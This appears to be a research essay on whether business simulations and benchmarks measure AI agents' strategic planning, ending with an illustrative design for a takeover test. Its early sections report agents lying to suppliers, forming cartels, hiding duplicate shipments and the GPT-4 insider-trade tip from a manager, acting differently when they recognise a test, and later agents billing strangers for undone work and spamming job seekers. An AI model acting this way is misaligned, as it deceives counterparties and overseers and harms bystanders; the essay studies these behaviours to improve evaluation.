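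By September the cartels had disappeared, at least in the four games between Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and refused each time. But all three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old distributor's prices. In another run it asked for a discount, was refused, and then told a new supplier that the discounted price was what it currently paid. The new supplier matched it. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

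That lie about the discount worked, but agents can score high without misconduct. GPT-6 Astra had the best solo average in September, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. Astra may be a better manager, though, so its score doesn't show whether it would earn more by lying.

### Instructions, pressure and enforcement

The instructions account for some of this conduct. Under them, the agent is judged "solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year, so every refund is a loss. The agents also had nobody to stop them. In July, management answered every complaint by saying that it might or might not act, and it never acted.

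Before joining one cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether collusion was "something I'd get reported for", noted that no rule seemed to forbid it and went ahead. On another occasion it refused because collusion was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs concluded that the model refused out of fear of the consequences, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons.

But the instructions can't explain why agents in the same game behaved so differently. In June, Fable 5 proposed cartels, Opus 4.8 joined them and GPT-5.5 stayed out, although all three had the same goal and the same absent management. Testing how much enforcement matters would require running the same models again with an explicit ban on collusion, or with a management that investigates and imposes fines. No such comparison is known for the Arena.

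Earlier studies did vary the instructions. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents couldn't communicate but could see past prices, and they settled on prices well above the competitive level. The researchers reminded some agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and warned others not to undermine their profits. Prices were higher with the warning, though neither set of instructions mentioned collusion.

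Programs can collude without a language model. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple learning programs could arrive at high prices by trial and error. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised them again. In a 2025 study of simulated auctions, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found that sellers colluded more when they could talk to one another, and that oversight and pressure from a boss also affected how much they colluded.

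The best-known study of insider trading by an AI agent involves a takeover. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a safety organization, made GPT-4 a trader at a fictional firm. Its manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed better results. A colleague then told it about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it traded on the tip about three quarters of the time. It usually hid the tip from the manager and gave another reason for the trade, such as market trends. It made the trade less often when it was under less pressure. Strongly discouraging illegal trades also made them less frequent, but didn't eliminate them.

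In 2024, Claudia Biancotti and colleagues at the Bank of Italy examined enforcement more directly by asking about a dozen models to act as the head of a financial firm that could use customers' money to cover its debts. The models differed greatly in how often they used the money, and both the expected profit and the strictness of regulation affected their choices, broadly as economic theory predicts. This fits Opus 4.8's reasoning about being reported. Agents would therefore probably commit more misconduct in a takeover test where no regulator ever acts than they would under supervision.

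### Recognizing the simulation

Several Claude models realized they were in a simulation. Opus 4.6 was one of them, according to a Sky News report reposted in Gay Pages SA's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If a model treats the test as a game in which nobody gets hurt, its lies are weaker evidence of how it would treat a real supplier.

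Awareness doesn't explain everything, however. Fable 5 also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided the misconduct that was easiest to detect, which wasn't always the most harmful.

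Recognizing a test can also lower a model's score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the paper describing the benchmark, including how the simulator calculates demand. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and finished 12th. A takeover agent that suspected every rival bid was a trap might likewise do badly for reasons that have little to do with planning.

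A model that recognizes a test may also behave better than it would elsewhere. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals are good news if it would refuse in a real business too, but the Arena can't show whether it would.

### The same temptations in a takeover

Far more money is at stake in a takeover, and many of the parties know things that investors don't. US law forbids most of the obvious ways to exploit that knowledge.

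| Temptation | Example | Main US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trading on inside information | A bidder's adviser buys the target's shares for itself before the offer is public | Rule 10b-5; Rule 14e-3 for tender offers |
| Misleading shareholders | A bidder says its financing is firm when it isn't | Section 14(e) of the Securities Exchange Act for tender offers; Rule 14a-9 for proxy statements |
| Hiding a coordinated stake | Three allied funds each buy 4% and say nothing | Section 13(d) of the same act |
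| Coordinating before clearance | A buyer and a target that still compete agree on prices | Section 1 of the Sherman Act; the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act |

Rule 10b-5 bans fraud in connection with buying or selling securities. An insider-trading case under it generally has to show that someone breached a duty, for example to an employer. Rule 14e-3 requires no such breach. Once a bidder has taken substantial steps towards a tender offer, nobody else may trade on confidential information that they have reason to know came from the bidder or the target. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld both rules as applied to a lawyer at the bidder's law firm who made more than $4 million by trading before a bid for the food company Pillsbury. A bank could break these rules without any agent planning to if its deal team and its traders used agents that shared a memory.

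The rules against misleading shareholders also cover half-truths, which are accurate statements that leave out something important. These can be hard to identify, as with Paramount's warning that Warner's shareholders might receive only $21.23 a share from Netflix. A program could check the arithmetic, but a lawyer would have to judge whether the warning was misleading.

Section 13(d) treats investors who act together as one investor. If together they own more than 5% of a company's voting shares, they generally have five business days to disclose it. Three funds that act together and own 4% each therefore have to report a combined 12%. A bidder acting alone can buy up to 5%, the size of the toehold in the earlier example, without disclosing it under this rule. But at a company as large as Warner, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act would require the bidder to notify the target and the government before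 its stake exceeded roughly $130 million, which is far less than 5% of the company.

The rules against gun-jumping, or coordinating before clearance, apply even when both sides want the deal. A buyer may plan how to combine the companies, but it can't start running the target until the waiting period ends. In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because the buyers had taken control of parts of the target's business too early.

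Agreements between rival bidders are harder to judge. In 1988 Macy's and Campeau were both bidding for Federated Department Stores, and Macy's withdrew in return for the chance to buy some of Federated's stores. A shareholder sued, arguing that the two had conspired to keep the price down. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that antitrust law didn't apply, because securities law already regulated joint bids and required bidders to disclose them. An automated check that treated every deal between bidders as a cartel would have been wrong about this one.

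Agents could also lie in takeover negotiations, as they did to suppliers. An agent representing a target might tell a bidder about a rival offer that doesn't exist, which could be fraud under Rule 10b-5. Refusing to reveal one's limit, however, is legal, and good negotiators do it routinely.

A court can delay a bidder for months for breaking an agreement. Companies that open their records to a possible buyer usually make the buyer sign a confidentiality agreement, often with a standstill, a promise not to make a hostile bid for some time. Martin Marietta held friendly talks with a rival, Vulcan Materials, then used confidential information from them in a hostile bid for Vulcan. In 2012 a Delaware judge blocked the bid for four months. In the Arena, an agent that broke a promise risked only retaliation.

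### The risks of building the test

The most direct risk of a realistic takeover test comes from using it to train agents. If the reward depends only on winning, training will reinforce any lie that works. Penalties help only if graders detect the lies. If a false claim is worth $100 million to the agent and graders catch it one time in five, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to make lying unprofitable on average. A heavier penalty also strengthens the agent's incentive to hide the lie.

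Refusing to build the test wouldn't remove this danger, since developers already train agents on business tasks. A test can at least reveal the problem before a company gives an agent real authority. Each new version needs testing, because in the Arena results GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers although earlier GPT models had not. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping some scenarios out of training, which should reveal whether an agent behaves well only in the scenarios it was trained on.

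A second danger is that the test would help people who want to misuse it. It would probably help corporate raiders only a little, since anyone who can finance a hostile bid can also afford good bankers and lawyers. Hostile bids are also legal and sometimes replace poor managers. Manipulating a share price takes much less money. In May 2015, a firm calling itself PTG Capital Partners filed a fake offer for the cosmetics company Avon with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Avon's shares briefly jumped by about 20%. The filing contained obvious mistakes that a language model could easily have avoided. Nobelis's offer for Warner failed only when Warner's advisers checked whether the money existed.

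Evaluators can leave out tasks that have no honest use, such as forging a bank letter. They can also publish scores and general findings while restricting access to the most effective harnesses and to transcripts of successful deception. Outsiders then can't fully check the results, but giving independent researchers supervised access would solve part of that problem. Testing defenders, for example by measuring whether an agent advising a target spots a fake bid, is less risky and directly useful.

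Real deal papers create a different risk because they contain trade secrets, employees' pay and sometimes information that could move a share price. DeepFinance removed identifying details from the records it used, but a well-informed model or reader may still recognize a company from its products and figures. Sending documents from a pending deal to an outside AI provider could break a confidentiality agreement. Harvey avoided the problem by inventing a company and its whole data room. Public filings on old deals, such as Warner's proxy statement, are another solution, though a model's training data may already include the outcome.

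The greatest danger to outsiders comes from connecting the test to the real world. An agent with a working email account could write to actual shareholders or journalists about a takeover that exists only in the simulation. If the test used a real company's name, a leaked press release might move its share price, as the Avon filing did. Live connections would make a test more realistic, but for most purposes simulated inboxes and a fixed copy of the relevant web pages give nearly the same information. Evaluators should use fictional companies, block all outgoing messages and trades at the network level, and keep real account details out of the agent's reach. An instruction not to contact anyone isn't enough, because GPT-4 sometimes made the insider trade even when its instructions strongly discouraged it.

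These safeguards also make it easier for an agent to realize it is being tested, because fictional companies have no past on the web and messages from outsiders never arrive. Evaluators can put warning labels on the copies that people handle but not those the agent sees, and they can give invented companies a consistent history. They should still check the agent's reasoning for signs of suspicion and report its conduct separately for runs where they find any.

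## Whether scores carry over to real business

An agent that plans well in a simulated takeover might be useless in a real one. Its score matters only if the test measures strategic planning (construct validity) and the score predicts how the agent does outside the test (predictive validity). A test can have either kind of validity without the other. A vocabulary test might predict fairly well which graduates will win promotion, because people who know many words tend to be good at other things too, but it doesn't measure management skill. A game could measure planning perfectly but predict profits poorly, if profits depend mostly on luck and location.

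Many benchmarks have weak construct validity, meaning that they poorly measure what they claim to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning but didn't define them clearly, and only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Tasks also often require skills besides the one being tested. For example, a model can solve a logic puzzle but fail because it gets a complicated answer format wrong.

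Scores in business simulations can also reflect things other than planning. One model in Market-Bench never submitted a valid bid, but it may still have had good commercial judgment. In CEO-Bench, a high cash balance could come from planning, good guesses about prices or careful bookkeeping, and a program with almost fixed settings earned more than any agent. A useful check would be to delete an agent's notes every simulated week. If the agent's score didn't fall, the test could hardly be measuring long-term planning.

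### What business games predict about students

Business schools have taught with simulated companies for decades, but few researchers have followed the players into their careers. *A Longitudinal Study of the External Validity of a Business Management Game* (Wolfe and Roberts, 1983) began with 142 students in their final year. Each student ran a company alone for ten weekly rounds, competing against seven others. Five years later, 82 of them reported their salaries, promotions and job satisfaction.

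Students who had ranked higher in the game tended to earn more. The correlation with salary was between 0.24 and 0.28, depending on whether the ranking used profit, return on investment, return on equity or a combination. A correlation of 0.25 means game results account for about 6% of the variation in salaries. With only 82 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.44. The links with pay rises and promotions were weaker and not statistically significant.

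Part of the link with salary probably reflects general ability. Grades in a student's main subject predicted salary about as well as game profits did (a correlation of 0.25), and students with better grades also made more money in the game (0.44). Adjusting for those grades reduces the correlation between game profits and salary to roughly 0.16, which could easily be chance in a group this small. Game profits were still a significant predictor in Wolfe and Roberts' analysis, which chose its predictors one at a time. But low English scores also predicted higher pay in that analysis, so some of its results may be coincidences.

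In Wolfe and Roberts's second study, *Peer Group Indicators of the External Validity of Business Games* (1992), 159 students played a business game in teams of four or five. After the game, the students ranked their teammates on qualities such as leadership and influence over decisions. The researchers followed 142 of the students for five years. All seven rankings were correlated with promotions, at 0.20 to 0.35, and five were correlated with income, at 0.16 to 0.21. None was related to job satisfaction. This is evidence that classmates can identify future managers after working together for a term, but it doesn't show that a company's simulated profits can be used to do the same.

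The measures of success were also rough. Students reported their own pay, and their recollections of the previous year's salary had a correlation of only 0.66 with what they had reported at the time. Forty-one took further degrees, which interrupted their earnings, and few had reached middle management after five years. Wolfe and Roberts didn't control for industry or local living costs.

An earlier study by Dwight Norris and Charles Snyder found no link. They followed up 100 students who had played a simpler game in teams, and 54% replied. Wolfe and Roberts blamed the simplicity of the game and the use of team scores, which hide what each player contributed. They may be right, but they suggested these reasons after seeing the result.

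Even if scores were shown to carry over to real business for students, the same might not be true for AI models. A student who handles a simulated company well is probably also good at reading people and keeping appointments, because these abilities tend to go together in people. A model can be excellent at one of these and very poor at another, especially if its developers trained it on similar simulations.

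### The office shop

For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a career follow-up is the move from Vending-Bench, a simulation published by Andon Labs, to real shops. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius. Anthropic wanted to see how the simulation's results would carry over to the physical world. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs restocked the fridge.

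Claudius lost money at first, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense if 99% of customers were Anthropic staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

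In the second phase, Anthropic used the newer Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 and improved the agent's tools. The stock list showed what each item had cost, and Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Weekly losses largely disappeared. Because the models, tools and instructions all changed, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models, though Anthropic thinks requiring this research was among the most effective changes. A second agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

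The shop's improvement is the best sign so far that progress in Vending-Bench carries over to real business, since newer models have also earned more in the simulation. But newer models also do better on nearly every other AI test, and Anthropic was judging a shop run by its own model.

Claudius coped worst with people who were trying to fool it. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one name. Claudius believed this and soon announced that a member of staff had been elected actual chief executive. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later persuaded the agent to give away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). These people were mostly amusing themselves, whereas a hostile bidder would have billions of dollars at stake and could make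 a false claim about shareholders' votes far more convincing.

Andon Labs used what it learned from its real vending machines to make the simulation in Vending-Bench 2 harder, adding delayed deliveries and suppliers who try to exploit the agent. Some of the simulated problems have therefore already occurred in real offices. This should make the simulation more realistic, but it won't prepare an agent for problems nobody has met yet.

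### Shops that need to find customers

An office shop has a steady supply of curious customers. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of whole stores and cafés (Fortune, 2026), which have had to attract their own. In San Francisco, the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year store lease and the goal of turning a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna hired staff, but it made scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after forgetting the attendance policy it had written. A visitor in September found the store without customers and losing money fast.

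Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, has done no better. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the model matches or exceeds revenue. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* notes that Andon Labs calls the café a controlled experiment for finding failures, not a commercial venture. Its losses are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do with a business chosen because it seemed likely to make money.

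Still, the contrast with the simulation is large. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of $15,515 in Vending-Bench 2, where a formula generates customers based on price, season, weather and day of the week. An agent that stocks popular drinks at a fair price will sell them. The best performers there worked steadily all year and bought stock cheaply, but neither habit attracts customers to an unknown shop. Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund has said that Luna can do each of a manager's tasks separately but may lack something more strategic.

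Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), reported in December 2026, was a more systematic test. Three leading models each invented and ran five real online businesses, with $1,000 in capital per business. Each business had a bank account, a browser and a way to take payments, but the agents couldn't send unsolicited messages and had to deliver within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

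| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. The acquiring-a-company game can reward timidity in the same way. Claude Fable 5.2 found nearly all the customers, most of them for permit reports and funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than it earned. About 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements led to a sale, compared with roughly 4% for businesses run by people. A new company often needs longer than 77 hours to recover its first advertising bill, so the ranking after six months could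 be quite different.

The outcome was worse in a test with fewer rules. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue, and several had spent most of their time idle. Qwen 3.8 had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done (Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices), and Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. A simulation without bystanders wouldn't have revealed this kind of harm.

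### Ranking ventures before anyone knew the result

Forecasting is easier to test in the real world, because an evaluator only has to wait for the outcome. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had models forecast the fundraising results of 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers collected the forecasts before the fundraising closed, so no model could have remembered or looked up the results.

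A model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and predicted each time which project would raise more money. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking and compared it with the amounts the projects eventually raised. They gave the same task to 346 managers recruited online. Three investors with MBAs also ranked all the projects, under supervision and without access to technology.

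Human forecasters' rankings had correlations of 0.04 to 0.45 with the actual ranking. Several leading models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. Gemini put about 79% of pairs in the right order, while the best human forecaster managed about 60%. Averaging several models' forecasts, or combining models with people, didn't beat the best model alone.

The 870 comparisons cover only 435 different pairs of projects, and all of them depend on the same 30 results, so the test was smaller than it sounds. With 30 projects, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.87. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the best of many models, so some of its lead may be luck. The gap between the leading models and the people is more convincing, because several models were well ahead. However, the managers were ordinary employed adults with some experience of comparing business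 options, and three investors can't represent their profession. In *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, Smelser (2026) reports that Csaszar himself says strategy has no equivalent of a world chess champion to beat.

The result is also narrower than the term "strategic foresight" suggests. Raising money on Kickstarter depends heavily on whether a written pitch appeals to the public, and a model trained on so much text may be unusually good at judging that. A project can raise a lot of money and never deliver a product. Like the merger forecasters, the models didn't have to act on their predictions.

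### Known payoffs and repeated trials

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde criticize simulations such as Back Bay Battery for testing models against known payoffs instead of real uncertainty. A simulation's designer decides when the new technology will take off and how much research it needs. A player who shares the designer's view of business will do well, even if real markets work differently. Changing the company's name, as Allen and McDonald did, prevents a model from recalling the answer but leaves the designer's assumptions in place.

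An evaluator can rerun a simulation with one thing changed, which is not possible with a real Kickstarter project. A test of planning needs repeated runs because a bad plan can succeed once by luck. But the measured effect of a change is known to hold only in the simulation until someone checks it against real companies.

The same model can also do well under one of the two approaches and badly under the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best forecaster in the Kickstarter tournament but did worse than the average student in Back Bay Battery, so its forecasting results would have been a poor guide to how well it managed the battery company. One model is hardly enough to establish a pattern, and each test had its own quirks.

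### Where companies will trust a score

These doubts may not stop companies from using AI for strategy. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI will enter strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure, not where the reasoning is deepest. The paper describes four levels of reasoning and treats how much authority a company will delegate as a separate question. The first level is predicting what will happen if things continue as they are. The second is estimating the effect of a familiar action, such as an acquisition. The third is working out what an untried alternative would bring, and the fourth is devising a new model of how a business could work. A company might delegate a task at any level if it can check the results, even without understanding how the AI reached them.

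By this argument, merger forecasting would come before takeover planning. A fund can score hundreds of forecasts within a year, while a company that makes one hostile bid in a decade has no comparable record to check.

Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026) debate whether better measurement would solve the problem. Csaszar wants strategy researchers to build more benchmarks, such as tests of how well AI predicts share price reactions to announcements, because AI systems need a clear signal to learn from. Teppo Felin replies that strategy depends on causal ideas that past data don't contain. He argues that a language model trained on everything written by 1633 would have rejected Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. Csaszar answers that people also learn only from the past, and that AI could make up for weaker judgment by searching far more possibilities.

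Whatever Felin's example implies about AI, it raises a problem for benchmark designers. An answer key written in 1633 would have marked Galileo wrong too, and an expert rubric for takeover strategy could give a good bid a low score because no one had tried anything like it. Scoring by live outcomes or a well-built simulation could recognize such a bid as good.

### Which scores have predicted anything

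Business students' results in one fairly complex game weakly predicted their salaries, while results in a simpler game predicted nothing. Teammates' opinions were somewhat better predictors, at least of promotions. For language models, the best evidence comes from forecasting. Jajal and colleagues' system learned from earlier mergers and then forecast later ones better than market prices did. In the Kickstarter tournament, models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge, tended to forecast better. The exam doesn't test business skills, so here too scores may have predicted success because they reflected general ability.

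No published study shows that an agent's score in a simulated company predicts its profits in a real one. GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2, a simulation, and its successor came first in MMM-Bench, a real test, but the first succeeded by trading and the second by hardly trading at all. High scores on general tests don't guarantee good work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The two models named in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

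To test whether scores carry over, researchers would have to run the same models in a simulation and in many real businesses, then compare the results. If the link were as weak as the one between students' game results and salaries, they would need about 120 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the correlation were 0.7, about 14 would be enough, provided that each model ran enough businesses to average out luck. Contested takeovers are far too rare and expensive for this, so the first such study would have to use something more common, such as small online shops or negotiations with suppliers.

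## How a takeover test could be built and scored

As of December 2026, there is no known benchmark of a whole takeover, proxy fight or merger review. The nearest precedent is a student exercise, *Euro Takeover! 2005 (F) EurolandBank A.G* (Bruner, Rimland and colleagues, 2005), in which teams play a corporate raider, its target, a friendlier bidder and a buyout firm. The raider's tender offer is about to expire, the target's board meets in a few hours, and traders will sell their shares to the raider unless someone offers more.

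AI researchers have simulated some parts of a takeover. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), for instance, language models play board members and vote on executives' proposals by majority rule. Allen and McDonald want future strategy benchmarks to include competing players, regulatory constraints and outsiders whose support the player needs, all of which are present in a takeover.

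### An illustrative design

The following design is an illustration with fictional companies and numbers. Tarn Foods makes frozen food and has 100 million shares, which trade at $30. The agent under test runs Alder, a larger food company that also sells frozen meals. The rival bidder is Birch, a drinks company. Tarn is worth $45 a share to Alder and $41 to Birch because of the costs each could cut by buying it, but neither knows its own figure exactly. Alder's first estimate is $50, and it can pay for due diligence to refine it.

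The simulator keeps a complete record of the contest, called the state. It includes who owns Tarn's shares, every offer and its terms, signed contracts and their termination fees, the money lenders have committed, the board's defences, pending lawsuits and reviews, and every message. All parties see the share price and public filings. The table shows each party's main moves and what else it knows.

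| Party | Main moves | Private information |
|---|---|---|
| Alder and Birch | make, raise or withdraw an offer; buy shares; arrange loans; sue; start a proxy fight; apply for merger clearance | own estimate of Tarn's value; own lenders' terms |
| Tarn's board | open the data room, negotiate, sign, adopt a poison pill, advise shareholders | Tarn's forecasts; letters from both bidders |
| Shareholders | sell, tender, vote or do nothing | the lowest price each would accept |
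| Court | allow, delay or block a move | the case papers |
| Regulator | clear the deal, demand documents, set conditions, sue | market data from the companies |

The contest can last up to a year of simulated time. Every action takes a set number of simulated hours, such as two to read a contract or eight to draft an offer, and deadlines keep running during that time. Because these times don't depend on the computer's speed, a slow server can't make an agent lose the deal. The run ends when someone completes a purchase, both bidders give up, or the year is over, so it continues after a merger agreement is signed.

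The evaluator can also change the law between runs. According to Armour, Jacobs and Milhaupt (2017), American rules give a target's board a lot of discretion over a hostile bid, while British rules leave the decision mainly to shareholders. An agent that always plans for American rules would waste weeks trying to win over the board in a run under British rules.

Gilson and Schwartz (2021), in *An Efficiency Analysis of Defensive Tactics*, argue that a board with strong defences can bargain for a higher price than scattered shareholders could, but that high prices may discourage anyone from bidding. A simulation in which two companies always bid would hide this effect and teach boards to resist as hard as possible. The bidder Birch should therefore decide for itself whether to enter the contest.

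One of Tarn's shareholders should be an activist fund. *The Evolution of the Market for Corporate Control* (2025) describes a shift since the 1980s from hostile tender offers to campaigns by large shareholders, who push a company to sell itself to an outside bidder.

### Who plays the other parties

Programs with fixed rules, language models or human experts could play everyone except Alder.

| Other players | Realism | Cost | Repeatability |
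|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | low, because they ignore any argument the designer didn't foresee | almost nothing | exact, given the same seed and moves |
| Language models | higher, but they may be gullible or collude | about as much per player as the agent itself | only on average |
| Human experts | highest | thousands of dollars per run | poor, since people tire and learn |

As in FM-Bench, this choice can change which agent ranks first. *ERPBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same 100 problems in running a cereal manufacturer. Each model played each problem once against fixed-rule companies and once in a market with the other five models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best against the fixed-rule companies, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in the shared market. The two versions had the same winner on only 21 of the 100 problems. Some of that disagreement may be luck, because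 each model played each version only once, but Gemini's average result was 56% higher in the shared market.

Language models may also collude without being told to, as GPT-4 did in the price-setting study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (2026), by Neves and Bussmann of Brazil's competition authority, reports the same behaviour in two other models. The results depended partly on whether the prompts were in English or Portuguese. If Birch and Alder colluded in this way, Alder's score would partly reflect Birch's cooperation.

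A hybrid of a program and a language model avoids some of these problems. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier test, TERMS-Bench, in which a program chooses the other side's moves and a language model only puts them into words. In the Tarn design, a program would decide how high Birch bids and whether the board signs. A language model would write their letters, read Alder's, and fill in a form about Alder's letters, noting for example whether each contains a personal guarantee. The simulator would check the answers against the state and pass them to the program, so a real guarantee would make the board more willing to sign but an empty boast would have no effect. But the form would cover only arguments its designer thought of.

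ERPBench suggests testing every agent against at least two kinds of opponent. Human experts are too expensive for routine use, but about twenty runs against them would show whether agents that beat the simulated board can also persuade real directors.

### Simulating the vote

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose that language models vote on behalf of investors in mutual funds, based on what each investor has said about their preferences. They haven't tested this system, but their formula suits a simulated vote. If shareholder *i* has invested *s*<sub>i</sub>, their share of the votes is

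*v*<sub>i</sub> = *s*<sub>i</sub> / (the sum of everyone's investments).

A model estimates the probability π<sub>i</sub> that this shareholder would vote yes, and expected support for the proposal is the sum of *v*<sub>i</sub>π<sub>i</sub>. For an agreed merger between Alder and Tarn, the estimates might look like this:

| Shareholders | Share of votes | Chance of yes | Expected support |
|---|---|---|---|
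| Index funds | 35% | 70% | 24.5% |
| Other active funds | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Merger arbitrage funds | 15% | 95% | 14.25% |
| Founding family | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Activist fund | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Small investors | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 59.75% |

The merger needs more than half of all shares, and its expected support is 60%. If every group splits its votes in these proportions, the merger always passes. If only the small investors split theirs, and each of the other groups votes as a block, independently of the others, the merger passes about 70% of the time. It passes in 98% of cases if the index funds vote yes and in only 4% if they vote no. An agent that understood this would spend most of its time on the index funds, but a simulation that used only expected support would give it no reason to.

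Fulay and colleagues suggest checking the models' predictions against real votes on existing proposals. American mutual funds have to publish their votes every year, so there is plenty of data. But these records don't show how a fund would have voted on a different offer, a gap that also limits the merger forecasters.

Simulated shareholders may also be too alike. Fulay and colleagues cite evidence that language models can caricature the groups they imitate and may predict majority groups better than minorities. Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026), in *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, found that models playing people with political views understated the variety within each group. If one model played fifty fund managers, all fifty might change their minds at the same price. Basing each simulated fund on a different real fund's voting record would help.

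### Simulating the regulator

Competition agencies publish guidelines on how they assess mergers, and parts of these are easy to program. Under their 2023 guidelines, the American agencies measure concentration by adding up the squares of all the companies' market shares. They presume that a merger harms competition if it raises this index by more than 100 points and either the index ends up above 1,800 or the merged company has over 30% of the market.

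Suppose Alder has 20% of the frozen-food market, Tarn has 15%, and four other companies have 25%, 20%, 12% and 8%. The index starts at 1,858. If Alder buys Tarn, the index rises by 600 points to 2,458 and the combined company has 35% of the market, so the deal fails both tests. If Alder agrees to sell brands with 13% of the market to a newcomer, the index rises by only 28 points. The sale would cost Alder some of its savings, and the value of $45 a share already includes that loss. Birch sells no frozen food, so the index wouldn't change if it bought Tarn. Tarn's board might therefore prefer a lower offer from Birch, and Alder has to decide whether to promise the sale at the start or wait until the regulator demands it.

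The index shouldn't decide the case by itself. *A New Solution to Market Definition* (2019) makes this point about the 2010 guidelines, under which agencies also considered whether new competitors could enter, whether the merger would make the companies more efficient, and whether the companies had powerful customers. The 2023 guidelines also let companies rebut the presumption.

Agencies sometimes estimate directly how much a merger would raise prices. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) gives the example of an agency that challenges any merger expected to raise prices by more than 5%. Judging by the paper's best model, an agency using a simple model of demand would have wrongly approved two imaginary mergers between books and wrongly challenged one. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) finds that the standard predictions are also inaccurate when companies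 don't compete the way the model assumes.

Designers can build such errors into a simulated regulator. The simulation's state would include how much prices would really rise, but the regulator would see only an imperfect estimate, which Alder could submit evidence to improve. In the United States, the agencies have to persuade a court to stop a merger, so a simulated court would make the final decision from the same evidence. The court could also decide whether a bidder had misled shareholders, because the state records facts such as whether the lenders had really committed their money.

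### Replaying a real deal or inventing one

A replay of the Warner contest would come with real documents and realistic participants. But an agent might remember the winning price, even if the names were changed.

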